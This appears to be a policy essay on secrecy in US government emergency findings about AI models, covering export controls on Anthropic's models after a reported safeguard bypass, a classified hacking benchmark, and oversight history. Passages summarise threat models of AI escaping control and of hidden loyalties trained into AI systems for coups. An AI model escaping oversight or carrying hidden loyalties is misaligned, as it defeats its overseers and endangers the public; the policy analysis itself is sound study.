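Anthropic's engineers and government officials met almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The organisations named in an annex no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

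The letter was vague about what had changed. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on release standards, but did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) objected that companies still did not know which risks justify government intervention or how imperfect a safeguard the government would accept.

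A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce may bring the requirement back if the company fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

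Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after controls that had lasted 18 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* gives a shorter figure, which is right only for the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Fable 5 now has a new filter that, by Anthropic's measurements, stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

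A Commerce spokesman cited the speed of the resolution as a success. Lutnick's public explanation was a post on X, in which he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was awkward because the president had signed an order on frontier models earlier that month that expressly did not create a licensing system.

### Executive Order 14409 and the silence at CAISI

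Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring a model's hacking ability. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director and several other officials before designating a model that passes the threshold as a "covered frontier model".

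A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model first. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide what to share.

There are sensible reasons to classify such a test. A published list of tasks would reveal to other countries which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But if the test is secret, a company cannot work out whether its next product will qualify, so it has to ask and cannot check the answer.

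Until then the main federal tester had been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that examines models before release and had published some of its assessments. In the week Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing while the executive order took effect. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results within the government. The Journal linked the instruction to growing worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

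Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked in a letter published on 30 June that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and did not ask for the classified benchmark. His argument was mainly about competition with China. CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid those models in a way a classified report could not have. Open findings also help researchers outside the government build better tests.

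Another drawback in the Fable 5 case was that the public learned what the government's testers thought of the model from the company that sells it. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the model's old and new safeguards during the negotiations and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was free to share only favorable findings.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Semafor reported that OpenAI had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand, and that the White House had asked it to limit the release to users the government approved. OpenAI announced the restriction itself, calling it a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks, though Axios noted that the company had also said such reviews were not sustainable.

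No official announced a finding about GPT-5.6. The classified benchmark was not due until August, so the request may not have rested on a formal designation. OpenAI complied anyway, two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best models in one evening. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to antagonize the White House.

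At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The executive order does not require developers to cooperate, but the letter to Anthropic showed what might happen to one that declined.

### The framework of August 2026

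The order also required officials to work with developers to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework.

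The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies went to the White House to review the framework. Some of its contents became public almost immediately. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the vetting would not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one, so the framework may have been less finished than the White House said. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask for the evaluation criteria and the basis of the controls on Anthropic.

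The White House told Semafor that it did not plan to publish the details. A columnist there wrote that governments do not approve medicines or test car safety by secret methods, and that a hidden process gives people little reason to trust the result. On the other hand, the columnist wrote, the science of testing AI is so immature that there may be little to hide. The columnist thought the real purpose was to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

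That last point is a good argument for hiding test results and thresholds, but a weaker one for hiding the procedure, such as how long a review takes or how a company can contest it. Secrecy about procedure also gives a commercial advantage to the large companies that attended the meeting, because they can plan their releases around the rules while a smaller competitor has to rely on press reports. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups from the left and the right jointly called for publication, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

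### How outsiders guessed at the grounds

The government never announced its finding about Fable 5, but people could tell from the shutdown that there was one, and they tried to work out the grounds from what they already knew about the parties. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, collected the first guesses within hours. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the shutdown was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had brought it on itself by advertising its product as a weapon. Others saw the shutdown as punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

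Foreign governments also had to guess, since their citizens and companies had lost access. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, concludes that outsiders could hardly know which side was right.

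Publishing the letter corrected the mistaken guess about its legal basis, but readers still could not determine the motive because Lutnick had left out the facts. In June, Just Security had suggested that the department fill this kind of gap by describing the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the chance that other models had the same weakness. The department could have done so in a page without helping any attacker.

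The secrecy did little to protect the sensitive information, because Anthropic said publicly on the first night that a bypass existed and roughly what it involved. The government's reasoning stayed secret, though it would have been much less useful than that information to a hacker and much more useful to Congress, other developers and Anthropic's customers.

The order to Anthropic became public quickly because it took away something people were already using. Nobody had GPT-5.6 yet, so if OpenAI had not mentioned the government's request, its customers would have seen an ordinary staged launch. The framework under Executive Order 14409 moves the government's review to the weeks before release, when the public is not yet using the model. Future findings may therefore stay hidden much longer than the one behind the Anthropic order, unless the developer discloses them.

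## Democratic control of a finding the public cannot see

In early 2026 the Pentagon publicly labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company sued, and a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). When the Commerce Department restricted the company's models that June, House members and a customer challenged the order within two weeks. People could contest both decisions because they knew about them. If a finding is classified, most of the people who would normally check it do not know it exists.

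### What each check loses

Congress has the most ways to control an emergency finding. Members can question officials in public, demand documents, withhold funding and change the law. To end an emergency that the president has declared, they must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so they usually need two-thirds of both chambers. They cannot assemble that majority when most members don't know about the finding and the rest are not allowed to discuss it. Executive Order 14409 does little to help them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

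Federal courts hear a challenge only from someone who can show that the government's action has harmed them or is about to, a requirement called standing. A developer that receives a secret order has standing, but it may not want to sue an agency that can delay its next product. Other people may be harmed without knowing the cause. If officials quietly persuade a developer to postpone a model, a start-up that was counting on the model knows only that the release is late. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

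Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to use the evidence, because the government can ask a judge to exclude state secrets, and some cases end as a result. Galison, in *What We Have Learned about Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy*, argues that judges handle confidential material all the time. They could read the secret documents in private while the agency prepared an unclassified account for everyone else. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter proposed a similar reform, but Congress never passed it.

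Inspectors general work inside agencies and investigate waste, abuse and illegality. They can have the clearances to examine a secret finding, so secrecy weakens them less than it weakens the other checks. But someone has to give them access to the programme, they can only recommend changes, and the public may never read their reports. They are also easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025.

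Journalists depend on people who know the secret and will risk their jobs, or prison, to reveal it. The Century Foundation's *Secrecy, Security and Self-Government* defends such disclosures, arguing that government has no legitimate claim to decide alone what stays secret, even in matters of defence. One reason to agree is that officials classify far too much. Hathaway (2021) blames a dysfunctional relationship between the three branches of government and the millions of people who make split-second decisions about how to mark a document. Voters depend on all the others, because they cannot punish or reward a decision until someone tells them about it.

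### Briefing eight members of Congress

The "Gang of Eight" are the congressional leaders whom a president may brief on a covert action instead of the full intelligence committees. Congress created the arrangement in 1980, after President Carter told neither committee in advance about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know.

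The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) sets out the conditions for limiting notice of a finding to eight members of Congress. The president must give written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days he must either show the finding to every member of the two intelligence committees or explain to them why he still cannot. The eight have no veto, but they can object in private. Over time they can also threaten the funding, because the CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. To cut that fund, however, they would have to persuade colleagues who do not know what it is paying for.

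Representative Jane Harman, one of the eight, complained in 2006 that they could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss a briefing with other members of their committees. Much of this seems to be custom. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that arguably no statute stops the committees' leaders from sharing what they learn with their own members. The Constitution also protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court held that he could not be questioned about it. Colleagues could still discipline a member who did the same today, and officials would presumably tell that member much less at the next briefing.

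Supporters of the arrangement say that it protects dangerous operations while keeping Congress involved, and that eight powerful people can raise concerns directly with the president. This argument is reasonable for a raid or a rescue, which an experienced politician can judge from a description, but it is weaker for an AI finding. Judging the Amazon report on Fable 5 took a security specialist, and a senator with no notes and no technical staff would have had to take the officials' word for what it meant.

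The Gang of Eight rule would not apply to most AI findings, because it covers only covert action. Other sensitive intelligence sometimes goes to a "Gang of Four", the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes this as a practice that committee leaders have generally accepted, though no statute provides for it. The NSA might brief the four on a model that crossed its classified threshold. It must also keep both committees informed of its intelligence activities, but its lawyers could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity.

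### The surveillance programme after 2001

The best-known test of these checks began on 4 October 2001, when President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international communications of people in the United States without a warrant if the agency suspected a link to terrorism. A 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, made such interception a crime unless a statute allowed it. The programme also collected in bulk the records of Americans' phone calls and internet use.

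Very few people knew about the warrantless interception. The first congressional briefing, three weeks later, went to the four leaders of the intelligence committees. On the special court that approves intelligence surveillance, officials told only the presiding judge. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access until he left in 2003. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Dennis Blair, the next administration's nominee for director of national intelligence, later told the Senate that the interception had not been covert action, so the rule limiting briefings to the Gang of Eight should never have applied to it.

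Yoo wrote the secret legal opinion and argued in it that Congress could not restrict the president's power to gather intelligence in wartime. Government inspectors later criticised him for leaving out the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling and for describing parts of the programme inaccurately. People who might have caught these errors could not read the opinion. In 2003 the NSA's inspector general and a senior NSA lawyer asked to see it, and the vice president's counsel refused.

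When new Justice Department lawyers reviewed the programme, they decided that part of it had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, declined to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it after Comey, the director of the FBI and others prepared to resign. This was a real check, but it depended on people inside the executive branch who happened to know about the programme and were willing to act.

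The congressional briefings did much less. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without his staff or a lawyer. He locked a copy in a safe because he had no other way to prove he had objected. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel in March 2004, later testified that congressional leaders had agreed that month that the surveillance should continue, but several of those present denied it.

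*The New York Times* learned of the programme in 2004 but held the story for more than a year, largely because the White House said publication would help terrorists. Voters therefore did not know about the programme when they re-elected Bush that November. The paper published the story in December 2005, and within five weeks the Justice Department issued a 42-page public defence. The defence relied heavily on the resolution that authorised force after the September 11 attacks, which had not been the core of Yoo's original argument.

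A federal judge ruled the interception unconstitutional in August 2006. The next year an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. By then the administration had placed the interception under the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress legalised much of it with more supervision, protected the phone companies from lawsuits and ordered several inspectors general to investigate. Their public report in 2009 found that most intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name specific successes that the programme had directly contributed to.

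The collection of phone records continued under secret court orders. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the collection but was not allowed to describe it, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had interpreted its powers. The warning was too vague for almost anyone to act on. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders, which was addressed to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could then prove that the order affected it. An appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later.

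Some secrecy was clearly justified, since a list of intercepted phone numbers would have helped the people using them. But there was little reason to hide the legal argument, because terrorists would have learned little from a dispute about presidential power, and better lawyers would have found the argument's flaws years earlier if they had been able to read it. Congress accepted much of the surveillance once it could debate it, so Bush could probably have asked for a new law much sooner without describing how the interception worked. In an AI emergency, the government could likewise state its legal authority publicly without revealing any software flaws.

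### Kant and Rawls on publicity

Bad legal work and weak oversight are practical objections to secrecy. Immanuel Kant raised a moral objection in 1795, writing that actions affecting the rights of others are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. If officials can succeed only by hiding their principle, because everyone it affects would oppose it, that suggests the principle is unjust.

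The publicity test applies to principles, so it can permit secret acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but that does not make it unjust, and the police can openly defend a general policy of surprise raids. Passing the test does not prove that a policy is right, since, as Kant admitted, a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to conceal anything.

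Kant's test can justify a policy of secrecy, but it does not show that any particular secret finding is honest. Officials could announce in advance that they will restrict a model without describing its danger when a description would help attackers, and the policy would still work. A policy of using export controls to punish companies that quarrel with the Pentagon, and calling it national security, would fail the test because announcing it would defeat it. Critics thought the order to Anthropic followed this second policy, and outsiders could not tell whether they were right.

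A vague principle can also pass Kant's publicity test easily. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a more general principle is more likely to survive publicity, and Kant never specified the right level of generality. The principle "We act secretly when national security requires it" would pass almost anywhere while ruling out almost nothing.

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept, an idea he called public reason. Protecting hospitals from hackers is such a reason, whether or not the public sees the evidence of a threat. Rawls also held that principles of justice should work as public rules, which means people must be able to find out what the rules demand of them and verify that others are broadly complying.

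Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a just society, so applying his view to one decision about software stretches it somewhat. Still, the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 falls well short of his standard that rules be public, because developers cannot see it and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats every company alike.

### Secrecy that the public has debated

The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accept most of the case for publicity but deny that it rules out secret policies. They argue that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they do not know about, but that some policies fail if citizens know about them. They therefore propose that the public debate the policy of secrecy itself. Citizens and their representatives can openly decide what kinds of information officials may withhold, who will review decisions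 to withhold it and when the secrecy ends, without learning the secrets.

It therefore matters whether people know that a secret exists. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret shallow if citizens know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they have no idea. Citizens can at least demand an explanation for a shallow secret. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. Ten more intelligence officers learning a secret makes it only slightly shallower, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers makes more difference because they have different duties and may object, as some did in March 2004.

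Pozen concedes that deep secrecy can be useful. He imagines health officials who discover an unknown virus and say nothing while they study it, because even a vague announcement could cause panic and stigmatise the sick. If the virus proves harmless, their silence may look wise. But their expertise in disease gives them no special skill in weighing public health against people's wish to take their own precautions, and by staying silent they make that choice for everyone. Likewise, the NSA can judge better than almost anyone whether an AI model can break into a network, but it has no special expertise in deciding whether hospitals should hear about it this week or next month.

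The American arrangements for AI partly meet Gutmann and Thompson's standard. The president published the order that created the classified threshold, so the public knows that secret assessments take place. But he issued it on his own authority, and the White House then withheld the framework that governs the reviews, so citizens have had little chance to debate the rules. Individual decisions can be even more secret, as the request to limit GPT-5.6 would have been if OpenAI had not disclosed it. The power to issue secret grid emergency orders comes closer to meeting the standard, because Congress debated it openly and set its limits.

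### Secret AI projects and concentrated power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy is especially dangerous when the secret is an AI system that matches the best human experts at every intellectual task, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicts that a company that builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to build better systems, because it will fear public anger, competitors and a shutdown. He expects the company to tell the White House, partly for protection, since a president who already shares the secret will probably treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

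Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. These decision-makers would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe that all was well. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that they would wrongly believe they controlled the system. If they did control it, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and might use that power to avoid answering for the risks they had taken.

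Under his remedy, the public would know what the best systems can do, and outside scientists would study them and criticise the developer's safety case, but the model's weights would stay secret. He suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He admits that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner as a result, and says he is not confident in the argument as a whole. The strongest part of it seems to be the part about error. Yoo's opinion went unchallenged for two years because almost nobody could read it, and a safety case for a new kind of machine is likely to contain more mistakes than a legal memo.

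*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how powerful people could use advanced AI to seize a country. Doing so has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but advanced AI could do their work. A leader could openly build systems that obey only him, or someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust. A small group could also gain sole access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking or military planning. The paper therefore recommends that several independent parties have access to the strongest systems and that outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties.

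A classified emergency finding could contribute to that last danger. If officials secretly stop a model's release and keep using it themselves, they have an ability that the public lacks and does not know about. The danger is limited at present because the government's reviews are short and voluntary, and rival companies tend to reach similar abilities within months. It would be much greater if the government controlled a project that was far ahead of all others.

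Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes controls for a government AGI project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from within. All of these controls could work without publishing technical secrets. But the board's independence would depend on its members' job security, and inspectors general have been fired despite believing they had some.

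### Delayed accountability, consent and the abuse of public emergencies

Defenders of secrecy reply that accountability can be delayed without being lost. The history of the surveillance programme partly supports them, since Congress, the courts and the inspectors general eventually examined the programme and it changed. But the delay lasted past a presidential election and ended only because of leaks.

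The most famous example defenders cite is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The War Department hid it from nearly all of Congress, telling only a few leaders in 1944 when it needed money. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld has argued that the survival of American democracy outweighed the loss of accountability. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska disputes that framing in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She argues that if a grave enough threat permits officials to break the rules, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the bar, until the rules no longer restrain anyone. She says instead that necessity never justifies such secrecy in advance, though a community may look back and have no reason to regret it.

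Officials who accepted that would have to act knowing that others will judge them later, and keep the records needed for that judgement. This approach is sensible for a short-lived order like the one Anthropic received, since a committee with access to the files could still decide whether the order was reasonable. It fails for the disasters that Kokotajlo and Davidson describe, because there may be no independent committee afterwards.

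Another reply is that elected officials can authorise secrecy on the public's behalf. The philosopher Christopher Kutz denies this, arguing that citizens cannot authorise what they know nothing about. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, answers that democratic decisions bind people because a fair procedure produced them, not because of their content, and that citizens regularly obey laws they have never read. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) adds that when a legislature turns a right to information into law, it also sets the limits of that right.

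This is a good answer to Kutz, but it works best where there was a procedure. It covers grid emergency orders, which Congress authorised by statute. It gives less support to a threshold the president created alone, and less still to a quiet White House request with no legal basis. Pozen also requires officials to use their authority faithfully and submit to review afterwards, and someone outside the agency has to be able to confirm that they do.

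Declaring an emergency publicly does not guarantee democratic control over it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. In 2019 President Trump declared one at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, had an emergency proclaimed in 1975 and used it to jail opponents and censor the press. A publicly declared AI emergency could also last for decades, and it might give a president more power than a secret finding would, because several of the statutes that grant the strongest powers require a declaration.

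Still, these emergencies were public, so people could challenge them. Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost it, and the emergency ended. Importers sued over the tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 under declared emergencies, and federal courts ruled that year that the statute did not allow them. The Iran emergency has lasted because few in Congress have cared to end it, and more disclosure would not change that.

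## Telling developers and defenders in confidence, and how long it holds

A government that keeps an emergency finding from the public still has to tell some people outside government. Officials do not train the models, maintain the software or run the banks, so they can do little about most AI emergencies alone. But they can warn the people able to act and ask them to keep quiet.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) explains that a private warning can succeed only if potential attackers either do not know that the dangerous ability exists or have no access to a model that has it. Defenders have time to prepare as long as one of these conditions holds. If the danger is that a system might escape its developer's control, the developer must also be able to contain it in the meantime.

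### Who has to act

| Emergency | Who must act | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The developer, cloud companies, network operators | How to recognise the system and shut it down |
| Theft of a model's weights | The developer, other developers, cloud companies | How the thief got in and what the model can do |
| Biological misuse | The developer, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Which orders are suspicious; only the developer needs the way round the safeguards |
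| Sudden jump in hacking ability | Software maintainers, then everyone who runs the software | Maintainers need the exact flaw; users need to know that a repair is urgent |
| Breakthrough abroad | Intelligence agencies, the military, allies | What the foreign system can do, but not who revealed it |

The number of people who need to know varies widely with the emergency. A breakthrough abroad may at first concern only a few intelligence and military officials. If a system escapes, cloud companies can disable its copies or refuse to host it, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Officials could reach the largest of those companies in an afternoon. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening so that it no longer depends only on an order's resemblance to known pathogens. They could start without learning how anyone had got past a model's safeguards.

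Software flaws are the hardest to keep secret. After the maintainer repairs a flaw, every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair, which can itself show an attacker where the flaw was.

### A system for confidential reports

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a reporting system based on how security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. A developer's staff, outside testers or government evaluators can act as "finders", who report a dangerous ability to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders.

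Their main example, written in 2024, resembles what happened with Mythos. A company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency. CISA confirms the result. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version of the plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, CISA then arranges a priority contract under which the developer and infrastructure companies use the model to find and repair flaws.

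Under that version, Congress would make the Commerce Department's export control bureau the coordinator, with about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. A different agency would lead the response to each type of risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go up to the president. The plan was meant to build on President Biden's reporting order, which is no longer in force.

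A company might still keep quiet because it fears that its trade secrets will leak or that regulators will punish it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends exempting the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, shielding companies from some kinds of liability and protecting whistleblowers. These protections would probably bring in more reports but make the system harder for outsiders to check. Even with them, a developer may hesitate to report on itself, because a report from Amazon led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

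### Clearances, foreign staff and competitors

If a warning is classified, only people with a security clearance can receive it, and the background check for one often takes months. Officials can sometimes give an executive temporary access, but the executive can't pass the details to the engineers who would do the work unless they have access too. Officials can avoid this problem by preparing an unclassified version, or by giving the warning privately without classifying it.

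Classified details are even harder to share with people who aren't US citizens. The United States gives clearances almost only to its own citizens, while AI developers employ many foreigners and free software has maintainers all over the world. OpenBSD, the operating system in which Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw, is based in Canada. If the NSA had found that flaw first and classified it, the agency would have had to declassify the details or get special permission to share them before the maintainers could fix the flaw.

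Competitors also have reasons to be careful in a shared meeting. Developers would need to compare test results to find out whether a danger is limited to one company's model. But each would then learn what its rivals can do, and an agreement to delay their products could look like a cartel. The Federation of American Scientists proposes protecting exchanges of safety information from antitrust lawsuits, as a 2015 law does for information about cyber threats. Congress would have to write that protection narrowly, or companies could use a safety meeting to agree on who releases what and when.

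Officials will often need outside experts to tell them whether a report is serious, but hiring them takes months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that the government has some capable AI security teams, but they are small and overstretched, and most of the expertise is elsewhere. It recommends a reserve corps of specialists who already have clearance, and "zero-hour" contracts that officials agree on in advance and activate in a crisis. Conflict-of-interest rules remain a problem, since many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it or for a rival.

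### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic and the US government tried a version of the confidential approach without a coordinator or any of these arrangements. Anthropic had briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors" on Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, many of its partner companies had already been using the model for several weeks.

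The programme lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers have anything comparable. Its 11 launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned.

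Mythos was good at finding flaws that people and older tools had missed. One flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws into a method for taking full control of a machine.

Anthropic kept little confidential except the details of unrepaired flaws, and it chose most of the programme's members itself. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The government therefore had some influence over the timing, but Hassett did not say how much.

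By June, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a mid-April memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, reported that software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found. In June, Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part. The head start was therefore valuable, but a government that planned to keep a similar finding quiet "until the flaws are fixed" would have to do so for a long time.

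Fortune (2026) reported that someone outside the restricted group gained access to Mythos almost immediately, and that by 23 April an unauthorised group had been using it continuously since its release, though apparently not for attacks.

### The bank meeting of 7 April

Officials could arrange the April bank meeting at short notice because most of the executives were already in Washington for other events. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed officials were worried about the whole financial system, and that the meeting was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

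Bloomberg reported the meeting on 9 April, two days after it took place. Hassett then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much the meeting achieved. Bessent and Powell were warning banks about a model that Anthropic had announced publicly the same day. JPMorgan was a launch partner, and Bank of America had been testing the model from the start, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, 2026). Over the next two weeks, other American banks said they had received access. The summons probably helped by making chief executives pay attention to a problem they might otherwise have left to their technical staff, but an open meeting would have done that just as well.

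The leak may even have helped, because it turned a private warning to a few executives into a fairly general one. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo cited the urgency of the meeting when it advised every company, not only banks, to list its software, speed up repairs and limit how far an intruder could move between systems. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported on 16 April that European Central Bank supervisors were preparing to question banks about Mythos.

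### Whom the warnings missed

CISA was the most surprising omission. O'Brien and colleagues had given it the leading role in their example, and power companies and hospitals look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first. Yet two weeks after the launch it had received only a briefing, while the NSA was using the model and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish why, but noted that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency got full access only in June and still had no clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model.

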